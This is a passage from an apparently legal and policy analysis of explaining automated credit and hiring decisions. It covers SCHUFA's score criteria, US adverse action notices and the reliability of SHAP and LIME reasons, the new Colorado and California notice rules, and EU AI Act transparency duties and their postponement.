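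SCHUFA justifies the address criterion by saying that people who have moved recently are statistically more likely to get into payment difficulties. It gives no figures with this explanation, so consumers cannot judge whether the deduction is the right size. Even if it is, Lena has never defaulted and loses points because of what other people did after moving. She can understand this and still consider it unfair, but she can at least object to a specific criterion, whereas CK could say only that her score made no sense.

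Publishing the criteria also changes how people behave. SCHUFA advises consumers to choose financial products they can keep for a long time, and to take out one large loan rather than several small ones. Some people who complained to the advice centres felt pressured to stay with expensive providers. Consumers can also game the score to some extent, in Cofone and Strandburg's sense of improving a result without becoming more deserving. A credit card held for 15 years earns 57 points more than having no card, even if its owner never uses it. Because gaining those points takes so long, the risk of manipulation is a weak argument for making the criteria secret again.

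Since 20 November 2026, SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most, according to Schaaf (2026) in *Schufa*. The new section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act also bars scoring companies from using age, sex, names, account movements and address data, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026). A month earlier, Hartmann (2026), in *Schufa*, still described the twelve criteria as current. If time at an address counts as address data, SCHUFA is no longer allowed to use a criterion worth up to 94 points, even if it explains that criterion clearly.

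## United States: the reasons a lender must give for refusing credit

In the United States, a bank that refused credit to a customer like Lena would itself have to give her the reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has required lenders to give reasons for refusals since 1976, whether an employee, a points table or a machine-learning model made the decision. The duty is fairly clear, but it is harder to fulfil when the model contains no list of reasons, because the usual methods of producing one can give different reasons for the same refusal.

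### What the notice must contain

ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, religion, sex and age. Congress added the duty to give reasons because it believed lenders who had to explain themselves would discriminate less. It also wanted applicants to be able to correct mistakes and see where they had fallen short. Under Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, a lender that refuses an application must send the applicant a statement of reasons, known as an adverse action notice, or explain how to get one. The same applies when a lender closes an existing account or worsens its terms, unless it does the same to nearly all accounts of that kind.

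A lender must give its principal reasons, which must be specific and "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders can use a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, but a lender breaks the rule if the real reason isn't listed and it ticks the closest item instead. The CFPB (2024) gave examples in Circular 2023-03, which set out how it read the law. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not an adequate reason, even if the lender treats profession as a guide to future income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had reduced limits partly because customers used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

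A notice can still be very brief. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that under the official interpretation of Regulation B, a lender may not leave out a principal reason but need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Balances too high in relation to credit limits" is enough, without a figure. The CJEU requires more from European companies, which must explain the procedure and principles they applied. But American applicants are entitled to a reason without having to establish that a machine made the decision or that a credit bureau's score determined it.

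A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires companies that rely on a credit score to disclose the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. A lender cannot simply copy these factors into its ECOA notice, because the reasons for a low score may differ from the lender's reasons for refusing credit.

### Getting reasons out of a model

A lender that uses a points table can find the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant's scores with those of other applicants. Regulation B's official interpretation describes two acceptable ways to do this, though it allows others. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

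This works because each factor has its own points, but a model made of several hundred decision trees does not assign points to factors. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) report in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* that lenders typically use feature attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP to give each input a number, and put the inputs with the largest numbers in the letter.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record and runs them through the model. It then fits a simpler model, usually a weighted sum, to the results, with the copies most similar to the original counting for more. The simpler model's weights serve as the explanation. They describe the original model's behavior only for records similar to this applicant's, and they can change with the random choice of copies and with how similarity is defined.

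SHAP is based on a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. In credit scoring, the inputs are the members, and the amount to divide is the difference between the applicant's score and that of a reference applicant. The calculation starts from the reference applicant's record and replaces its values with the refused applicant's, one input at a time. Each replacement changes the score. The size of the change can depend on which inputs have already switched, so the method goes through every possible order and takes the average. For input *i*, the Shapley value is

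φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that does not contain *i*, including the empty set. The number of inputs in *S* is |*S*|, and *v*(*S*) is the model's score for a record with the refused applicant's values for the inputs in *S* and the reference applicant's values for the rest. The second bracket is the change in the score when *i* switches after the inputs in *S*. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly those inputs switch before *i*.

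Twenty inputs can be combined into more than a million sets, so SHAP software relies on approximations or on shortcuts that work for decision trees. It also usually averages over many reference records instead of using one.

### One refusal, two leading reasons

Suppose that a lender approves everyone who scores at least 640. It refuses an applicant who earns $40,000 a year, uses 80 percent of her credit card limit and scores 600. Reference applicant A earns $90,000, uses 10 percent of her limit and scores 700. Reference applicant B earns $60,000, uses 75 percent and scores 640, just enough to pass. The model gives these scores when the lender mixes the records:

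| Record | With reference A | With reference B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference applicant's income and card use | 700 | 640 |
| Refused applicant's income, reference applicant's card use | 690 | 605 |
| Reference applicant's income, refused applicant's card use | 660 | 630 |
| Refused applicant's income and card use | 600 | 600 |

With reference A, switching income first lowers the score from 700 to 690, a change of −10. Switching it after card use lowers the score from 660 to 600, a change of −60. The Shapley value for income is the average of these two changes, −35. For card use, the change is −40 if it switches first and −90 if it switches second, so its value is −65. The two values account for the full 100-point gap, and the notice would list card use first.

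With reference B, income lowers the score by 35 points if it switches first and 30 if it switches second, an average of 32.5. Card use lowers it by 10 points if it switches first and 5 if it switches second, an average of 7.5. The two averages add up to the 40-point gap, and income now comes first by a wide margin.

Both calculations use the same model and the same refused applicant. Reference A shows why she falls short of an excellent applicant, and reference B shows why she falls short of one who barely passes. Either comparison is reasonable, but the notice would not state which one the lender had used. This matters because if she read that her income was too low and raised it to B's $60,000, she would score 630 and the lender would refuse her again. If she instead paid off enough of her card debt to match A's 10 percent, she would score 690 without earning any more.

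Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often the choice of reference group changes the leading reason for a refusal. They generated artificial credit files with a known risk of default and trained a model of the kind lenders use, in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. For 400 refused applicants in each of five runs, they calculated Shapley values twice, once against 50 randomly chosen people who had narrowly passed and once against the 50 narrow passers whom the model treated as most similar to the applicant. The leading reason differed for 32 percent of applicants.

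One applicant in the simulation had recently fallen at least 90 days behind on an account and was using 53 percent of her card limit. The random group used just as much of their limits on average, but only about half of them had paid late, so late payment was by far the main reason for refusing her. Everyone in the similar group had paid late, but they used only 27 percent of their limits, so card use became the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large. Everyone in both groups had barely passed, so a lender could use either group under Regulation B's first method, and its choice can determine which main reason it gives in the letter.

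Errors in the model mattered much less. When Sudjianto and Burakov replaced the trained model with the true risks and kept the same references, the leading reason stayed the same for 93.2 percent of applicants. This is encouraging about the model, although real credit data are messier than simulated data. It also means a lender could greatly improve its model without settling which reason to put first.

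### Reasons that offer no way to approval

An accurate reason can still be useless to someone who wants to be approved next time. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun tested how often this happens using three public credit datasets: 5,842 home-equity borrowers from FICO, 1,000 German loan applicants, and 120,268 people from a competition called Give Me Some Credit. They trained three kinds of model on each dataset and produced up to four reasons, the maximum regulators recommend, for everyone the model refused.

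They then checked every feasible change to a single input, respecting limits such as that a person's age cannot change at will and the number of late payments cannot fall below zero. They counted an input as responsive if at least one feasible change to it, with its knock-on effects, led to approval. The table gives their results for logistic regression, the simplest of the three models, as percentages of refused applicants.

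| Data | One change can lead to approval | No change can | SHAP gave no responsive reason | LIME gave no responsive reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity | 41.0 | 22.2 | 77.3 | 92.7 |
| German loans | 74.2 | 7.4 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4 | 15.6 | 46.8 | 65.5 |

The applicants missing from the first two columns would have to change at least two inputs together. The attribution methods are only partly responsible for the poor figures in the last two columns. On the FICO data, 59 percent of refused applicants had no responsive input for any method to name. SHAP named one for 22.7 percent of refused applicants, a little over half of the 41 percent who had one, and LIME named one for 7.3 percent. Removing inputs that nobody can change, such as age, before choosing the reasons raised SHAP's figure only to 29.7 percent.

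Cheon and colleagues instead propose ranking inputs by a responsiveness score, the share of feasible changes to an input that would lead to approval. In their example, a model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve her if she had two loans or none, but not if she had one. Two of the three possible changes work, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works and scores 1. Age scores 0 because she cannot change it. A notice based on these scores would list the guarantor first, then the loans, and leave out age.

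It seems odd that a model would approve someone with two loans or none but refuse her with one. Cheon and colleagues found similar behaviour in a model trained on the competition data. It refused one person who was using 99 percent of the available credit, and would have approved that person at 66 percent but not at 55 percent. Another, with a monthly income of $4,100, could have been approved by earning at least $581 less. Telling these people only that the reason was "credit utilisation" or "income" would have misled most of them. A counterfactual explanation, like the ones in the Austrian case, would at least have given them a figure at which the model would approve them.

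However, responsiveness scores could not replace the notice that ECOA requires. When no change could alter a person's result, Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation and alerting the model's developers or a regulator. A lender that did only this would break the law, because those people are entitled to reasons too. It would also break the law by omitting a principal reason because the applicant could do nothing about it. Someone refused because of an old bankruptcy should be told so, even if she can only wait. In their basic form, the scores also treat every feasible change as equally easy, although finding a guarantor may be much harder than repaying a loan. They would be most useful if lenders added a line to the notice telling applicants what would lead to approval, or that nothing currently would.

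### Which explanation is the accurate one?

Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to be accurate but doesn't require them to be useful, so a lender might argue that it only needs to test whether its explanations are faithful to the model. Researchers have devised many such tests, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that three well-known ones can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful.

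The first test, infidelity, changes the inputs slightly and checks whether the attribution numbers predict how much the output changes. The second, sufficiency, keeps only the inputs listed in the explanation and checks whether the model still gives nearly the same output. The third, comprehensiveness, removes those inputs and checks whether the output changes a lot.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. Suppose a model puts an applicant's risk of default at 95 percent, and her file shows a missed loan payment, a debt sent to a collection agency and a nearly full credit card. One explanation names the missed payment and the other names the card. With only the missed payment on file, the risk would be 80 percent, and with only the card it would be 40 percent, so the missed payment is better on sufficiency. But removing the missed payment lowers the risk only to 93 percent, because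 the collection record gives the model much the same information. Removing the card lowers it to 80 percent, so the card is better on comprehensiveness.

Neither test is mistaken, since one checks whether the named reason would have been enough for the model's result and the other whether the result depended on it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "accurate" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what the explanation claims, and that the explanation's purpose should determine what is specified. They try this out on a procedure for writing adverse action notices that Wells Fargo researchers proposed and the bank later sought to patent. The procedure groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history, and calculates Shapley values for the factors against an approved reference.

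A good argument for choosing a reference applicant close to the pass mark is that a notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving her. One of Regulation B's own methods also compares the refused applicant with people near the pass mark. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, whose value for each input is better than that of three-quarters of people.

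Inputs that act together are harder to rank as reasons. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose short credit history and high card use raise her log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Late payments independently raise them by 3, and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The Shapley method splits the joint effect equally, giving credit history and card use 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the card figure alone would remove the full 4, more than correcting either input named in the notice. If the credit bureau had reported the card figure wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it, because the notice would not mention card use.

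A lender could instead rank each factor by the effect of changing it alone. That method fails in the opposite situation, where the model applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so each appears to have no effect. The Shapley method would divide the penalty between them.

### How far SHAP can be relied on

An explanation should also be stable, so that a lender that retrains its model on the same data does not start giving different reasons. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, changing only the random starting point, and found that the models were almost equally accurate. For each model, they ranked 79 inputs by their total SHAP values across all customers. The rankings agreed closely, scoring 0.9775, where 1 means perfect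 agreement. The customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 of the models and second in the other four.

Inputs in the middle of the ranking changed position much more. One of them, which recorded whether a customer had carried over a card balance in August 2005, took 25 different positions between 15th and 61st. These shifts could matter even though a notice gives only the top few reasons. Lin and Wang ranked inputs for the whole population, and an input that matters little overall can be the main reason for one person's refusal. Their result is good evidence that SHAP describes a model's overall behavior consistently, but only weak evidence that it gives individuals consistent reasons.

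*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim, 2024) raises a more fundamental objection. It covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the reference output, and linear if the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of the attributions for each. The paper proves that, if the model can be flexible enough, someone who sees only the attributions may be unable to do better than random guessing about how the model behaves near the applicant, such as whether raising an input slightly would raise or lower the score.

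The example of the lender with a pass mark of 640 shows why this can happen. The Shapley values against reference A depend on four scores, all for card use of either 10 or 80 percent. Another model could give the same four scores, and so the same values of −35 and −65, but lower the applicant's score if she reduced her card use from 80 to 70 percent. No one could distinguish the models using only these two values. Cheon and colleagues cite the theorem as one explanation for their results.

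The theorem shows that SHAP comes with no guarantee for this purpose when the model can take almost any shape, not that SHAP usually misleads people. A lender can restrict the shape, for instance by allowing only models in which higher card use never raises the score. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, which is the approach behind responsiveness scores.

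SHAP can reasonably be defended as a way to write adverse action notices. ECOA requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, but not to predict what will happen if the applicant changes something. Once a lender has fixed the reference, Shapley values account for the entire difference between the applicant's score and the reference score, without double-counting or omitting joint effects. Even Cheon and colleagues note that the approach has a reputation as a principled attempt to identify the reasons the law requires. Many of the objections to SHAP concern uses for which its values were not designed.

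The defence holds only if the lender chooses one reference group in advance and uses it for every applicant. A lender that can choose afterwards can look for the comparison that produces the most innocuous reason, and no applicant could tell. Requiring lenders to record their reference group and why they chose it would remove much of this freedom with little extra work. Lenders could also avoid most of these problems by using a readable model, as SCHUFA now does, although they would still have to decide which of an applicant's lost points to mention first.

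### Who enforces the duty

The CFPB addressed AI models in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, from May 2022, it said that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit however complex their algorithms are, even if they do not understand the technology well enough to do so. A lender in that position has to stop using the model for credit decisions, a conclusion the CJEU did not spell out for European companies. In Circular 2023-03, from September 2023, the CFPB warned about checklists and vague wording.

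In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with many other guidance documents. The CFPB had described its circulars as general statements of policy that imposed no legal requirements. ECOA and Regulation B still require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, and still forbid ticking the closest item on a form. Lenders no longer had the bureau's view of particular cases, such as the applicant refused because of her profession, and had less reason to expect a federal investigation.

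According to Shanklin and colleagues, a 2026 federal rule removed the effects test from Regulation B. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. The rule kept the ban on intentional discrimination and did not change the notice requirements. Adverse action notices may reveal that a lender used a suspicious factor, but they are a poor substitute for the effects test, which concerned results across whole groups.

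State attorneys general, the banking regulators and the Federal Trade Commission can also enforce federal consumer finance laws, and consumers can sue under some of them. In July 2025, two months after the circulars were withdrawn, Massachusetts attorney general Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. Her office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for discriminatory results. One model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which the office said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The office also alleged that Earnest had not given applicants accurate reasons in its adverse action notices.

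Earnest agreed to test its models, adopt written policies for them and report to the attorney general. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled on the allegations or decided how accurate a reason drawn from an AI model has to be. But the case shows that a state can investigate lenders' models when the federal regulator is less interested.

### Colorado and California: notices beyond credit

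Americans who are turned down for a job or a flat have no general right to the kind of reasons a lender must give. From 1 January 2027, new rules in Colorado and California will give some of these applicants information about the automated systems involved.

Colorado first passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required organisations to take steps to prevent discrimination by their AI systems. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. On 14 May the state replaced it with a narrower act that focuses on notices, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

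The Colorado General Assembly's new act, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to lending, employment, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential government services. It covers any system whose output has more than a trivial influence on a decision, even if a person makes the final choice. An organisation must announce beforehand that it uses such a system. If it decides against someone, it must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. They can also have factual errors corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable.

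The act does not expressly entitle a rejected tenant to the principal reasons for the decision. The human reviewer must have access to the main factors behind the system's output, but the organisation does not have to pass them on to her. She might learn that a named company's score played a part and that it drew on court and rental records, but not which record counted against her. The organisation can also withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so, whereas in the EU an authority or a court would have to weigh a trade-secret claim. Unlike a borrower under ECOA, she cannot sue under the act, which leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

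A lender's federal adverse action notice will satisfy Colorado's law only if it also contains what the state requires, so many lenders will have to add a few lines about their systems. The act requires lenders to tell customers the types, categories and sources of the data AI used to refuse them credit, and how to request the data itself. This is narrower than the requirement reported by Crosman (2026) in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, that banks show customers all of that data.

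The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January, which can specify how organisations describe a system's role. The attorney general's department published an interim draft on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the final rules would come too late for businesses to prepare, and asked for another twelve months. The department had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The privacy organisation EPIC and two other consumer groups wanted stronger rules.

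California's rules, made under the state's privacy law, reach fewer systems but give people more information about them. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two regimes. California covers lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but not insurance or public benefits. Its rules apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data. They also apply only where the system substantially replaces human judgment. A business falls outside them if a reviewer understands the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the power to change the decision. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, this exception gives businesses a reason to have a person review the score before refusing credit, though a reviewer who merely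 approves the output would not meet the test.

Where the rules apply, a business must explain before using the system which categories of data affect the output and what part any human plays. It must generally let people opt out or appeal to someone who can overturn the decision, with exceptions that include some hiring tools. Afterwards, according to Zweifel-Keegan, people can ask for the output about them, the parameters that produced it and an account of how the business used it. For a points table, this could be a full explanation. If the system consists of 300 decision trees, the business will have to summarise them, and will face the same choices of method and reference as a lender writing an adverse action notice.

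## The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

In Colorado and California, the organisation that makes a decision must give people a notice about the system it used. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also requires the system's developer to supply information, much of it before any adverse decision. These duties cover high-risk systems, which include stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They also include safety components of regulated products such as medical devices.

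Most of the duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into products to 2 August 2028.

### Who owes what to whom

Suppose a software company sells a tool that gives job applicants a score from 0 to 100, and a supermarket chain buys it. One of the chain's recruiters reads Marta's application, sees that she scored 41 and rejects her. The software company is the provider, the supermarket chain is the deployer and Marta is the affected person.

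| Article | Who owes it | To whom | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Authorities and certification bodies | Technical documentation |
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Output the deployer can interpret, and instructions for use |
| 14 | Provider, with the deployer | The deployer's staff | The means to oversee the system |
| 86 | Deployer | Affected person | An explanation of the decision |

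The technical documentation must show that the tool meets the Act's requirements and give authorities the information they need to check this. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, summarise the documentation's contents as the system's design, logic, parameters, performance and interpretability. Article 11 does not entitle Marta or the public to read any of it.

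Article 13, reproduced in RGPD's *Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, requires the software company to make the tool "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The company must also supply instructions with "concise, complete, correct and clear information" that the supermarket can understand.

Article 14 requires that the people who supervise a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and stay aware that people tend to rely on such output too much, according to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk (*Article 14*). *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that oversight is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy.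 Helping people understand a system can conflict with keeping them alert to its mistakes. In the flat-price experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its large errors.

### Does Article 13 require an explainable model?

Article 13 leaves room for dispute over whether the software company must be able to explain the tool's scores or only document the tool well. The answer depends largely on what it means to interpret an output.

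The recruiter might only need to know what a score of 41 means. The provider could explain in the instructions, for example, that a third of past applicants with similar scores did well in the job, and that the tool is wrong more often about people who have changed careers. It can do this even if the model is a black box. But if interpreting the score means knowing why Marta got 41 instead of 60, the provider needs a readable model or a post-hoc explanation.

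The AAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, treats Article 13 as a duty to supply instructions, and explainability methods as one practice that helps. The Article's wording partly supports this reading. Transparency only has to be sufficient and of an "appropriate type and degree", and the instructions have to describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which suggests that some lawful systems have no such ability.

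The structure of Article 13, however, supports the stricter view that good instructions are not always enough. Its first paragraph covers the system's design and its second covers the instructions, so the first would add little if good instructions always sufficed. The preamble, which is not binding, also favours this view. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72* links the duty to the opacity and complexity of some AI systems, and says that their design should enable deployers to understand how they work.

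The documentation view fits the text better, because Article 13 does not ban opaque systems. But if the recruiter cannot tell from the instructions when to distrust a score of 41, the provider has not enabled her to use the score appropriately, however much documentation it has written.

Some readable models may not be subject to these duties. In the General Secretariat of the Council's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of governments' remarks on a draft of the amendment, Germany asked for guidelines stating that systems based mainly on statistical models such as logistic regression are not AI systems under the Act. On that view, a points table like SCHUFA's could be exempt. This would give lenders a reason to use readable models, but the exemption would apply even if they kept the points table secret.

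### What Marta can ask the supermarket

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, Marta can ask the supermarket for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The supermarket would have to tell her, for instance, that recruiters rarely interview anyone who scores below 50 and that her short employment history counted against her.

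The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a stand-alone high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not cover systems for critical infrastructure or systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. A patient would therefore generally have no Article 86 right to an explanation of a diagnosis based on AI in a medical device.

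Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The consumer federation BEUC concludes in a footnote to *Consumers' right to explanation* that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. If the supermarket had automatically rejected everyone who scored below 50, Marta would have had to rely on the GDPR. Because a recruiter weighed her score against the rest of her application, it is doubtful that the GDPR right applies, and Article 86 can apply instead. Companies can therefore gain less by having a person review a score before they refuse someone.

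AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, expects Article 86 to have a limited effect because it is secondary to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. This may underestimate Article 86, since employers and lenders often keep a person involved in decisions, and the GDPR handles those cases worst.

It is less clear how much the explanation must contain. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the standard from CK's case applies to Article 86 too, because the CJEU was also interpreting the word "meaningful" and found a right to an explanation. This is plausible, but the GDPR refers to the logic involved in automated decisions, whereas Article 86 refers to the main elements of a decision. A court could therefore require less detail about the model under Article 86. BEUC also wants guidelines under which deployers would explain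 decisions unprompted, give reasons for any refusal to explain, and provide enough information to support a complaint to the authorities.

The supermarket may be unable to give Marta a proper explanation because the software company has the model. Article 13 requires transparency "with a view to" the duties in Chapter III, Section 3, but the duty to explain decisions is in Article 86, in Chapter IX. The software company could therefore argue that it never had to design the tool so that its customers could explain a rejection. The CJEU closed a similar gap for credit scores by making the credit bureau responsible for the explanation. Article 86 leaves that duty with the deployer, here the supermarket, so a careful supermarket would require the necessary information in its purchase contract.

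### Scoring ten explanation methods

Sovrano and colleagues scored ten post-hoc methods for explaining black-box systems against Articles 11, 13, 14 and 86. They started with more than 100 methods covered in 30 surveys and kept those that at least ten surveys discussed. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, and a lawyer on the team judged which properties each article requires.

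For Article 86, they decided that an explanation should be faithful, robust and short. A faithful explanation names every input that had an influence and no others. A robust one is stable and hard to manipulate. They treated resistance to manipulation as only partly required and gave it half weight. The table shows their ratings for SHAP and LIME, the methods that US lenders typically use.

| Property | Weight | SHAP | LIME |
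|---|---|---|---|
| Names no irrelevant input | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Misses no relevant input | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Stability | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Resistance to manipulation | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Sparsity (few inputs named) | 1 | 3 | 3 |

To get a score for each group of properties, they divide the ratings by 5 and take the weighted average:

*w* = Σ λ*ₛr*ₛ / Σ λ*ₛ*

Here λ*ₛ* is the weight of property *s* and *r*ₛ is the method's rating on it, divided by 5. The final score is the plain average of the three groups.

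| Group | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | (1.0 + 1.0) ÷ 2 = 1.00 | (0.4 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.40 |
| Robustness | (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ 1.5 = 0.80 | (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2) ÷ 1.5 = 0.20 |
| Sparsity | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Mean** | **0.80** | **0.40** |

SHAP scored highest for Article 86. Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, came second with 0.68. Three other methods score 0.67 under the same formula, including DiCE, which searches for counterfactual explanations. Partial dependence plots, which show a model's average response to an input, were not eligible because they cannot explain a single decision. SHAP also scored highest for Articles 13 and 14 together, with 0.84, and for Article 11, with 0.76.

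These figures are less exact than they look. ChatGPT produced the initial ratings, and Sovrano and colleagues revised each one after consulting the literature. The results are expert opinions expressed as numbers, not measurements of how the methods performed on real decisions. The scale also inflates the scores of weak methods, because a rating of 1 earns 0.2 even though it means the method lacks the property entirely. If that rating earned nothing, SHAP would score 0.75 and LIME 0.25.

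Changing the weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the ranking, but the ratings are easier to dispute than the weights. The study gives SHAP full marks for faithfulness, assuming that the software calculates exact values, and notes that approximations can be less faithful. It calls SHAP stable for a fixed model and input, but Sudjianto and Burakov found that the leading reason it gives can change with the reference group. If SHAP's two faithfulness ratings fell to 4 and its stability rating to 2, its Article 86 score would be (0.80 + 0.53 + 0.60) ÷ 3 = 0.64, moving it from first place to fifth.

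Sovrano and colleagues warn that a high score for an explanation method does not prove compliance. SHAP can divide Marta's 41 points among her qualifications and work history, but it cannot show what the recruiter did with her score, which Article 86 also requires the supermarket to explain. The study also leaves out readable models, which would make many of these methods unnecessary if used in place of black boxes. The study is most useful for ruling out poor methods. LIME scored lowest of the nine methods eligible for Article 86, so a company would need a good reason to rely on it.

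### The postponement and the missing standards

The amendment belongs to the same package as the proposed changes to the GDPR but moved much faster. Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). It took effect on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reports.

The final text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the delay mainly on the grounds that standards and guidance were late and national authorities were not ready. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one can presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Standards matter especially for transparency, because engineers need a more specific criterion than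 "sufficiently transparent" to test a system against. A standard could, for instance, limit how much an explanation may change when someone reruns the method that produced it.

In July 2026 the law firm Cobalt described the harmonised standards and Commission guidelines as still in development. The Commission's guidance on which systems count as high-risk was due by 2 February, but in August Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, still called it a draft.

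The Commission had proposed that the duties start once it decided enough support was available, and no later than the present dates. Germany, Ireland and Estonia preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan around, and the final text adopted them. The duties will start on those dates even if the standards are late again. Most of the Act will no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

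According to the General Secretariat of the Council, Austria suggested keeping the original date and delaying only the penalties. Authorities could have advised companies and ordered corrections in the meantime. This would have answered the complaint that companies faced fines for missing a target nobody had defined, without suspending the duties.

### Systems that may never have to comply

The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. Postponing the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months therefore also exempts any launched in those months. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, says a hiring system launched before December 2027 could stay outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the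 European Parliament, called the provision a "loophole" that encourages companies to launch their riskiest systems early.

Under the final text from the European Parliament and Council, the exemption also covers new copies of older systems. A provider that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The software company could therefore sell Marta's tool to new customers in 2035. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Spain wanted that deadline for all older systems because it thought the exemption left them "devoid of effective regulatory oversight", according to the General Secretariat of the Council, but the final text does not include this.

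The number of exempt systems will depend on what counts as a significant change in design. Developers often retrain scoring models on newer data, because applicants and the economy change. If authorities count retraining as such a change, most older systems will come under the Act within a few years. If they do not, a provider could retrain a model regularly and keep the exemption. The GDPR and discrimination law still apply to exempt systems.

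### Does Article 86 apply yet?

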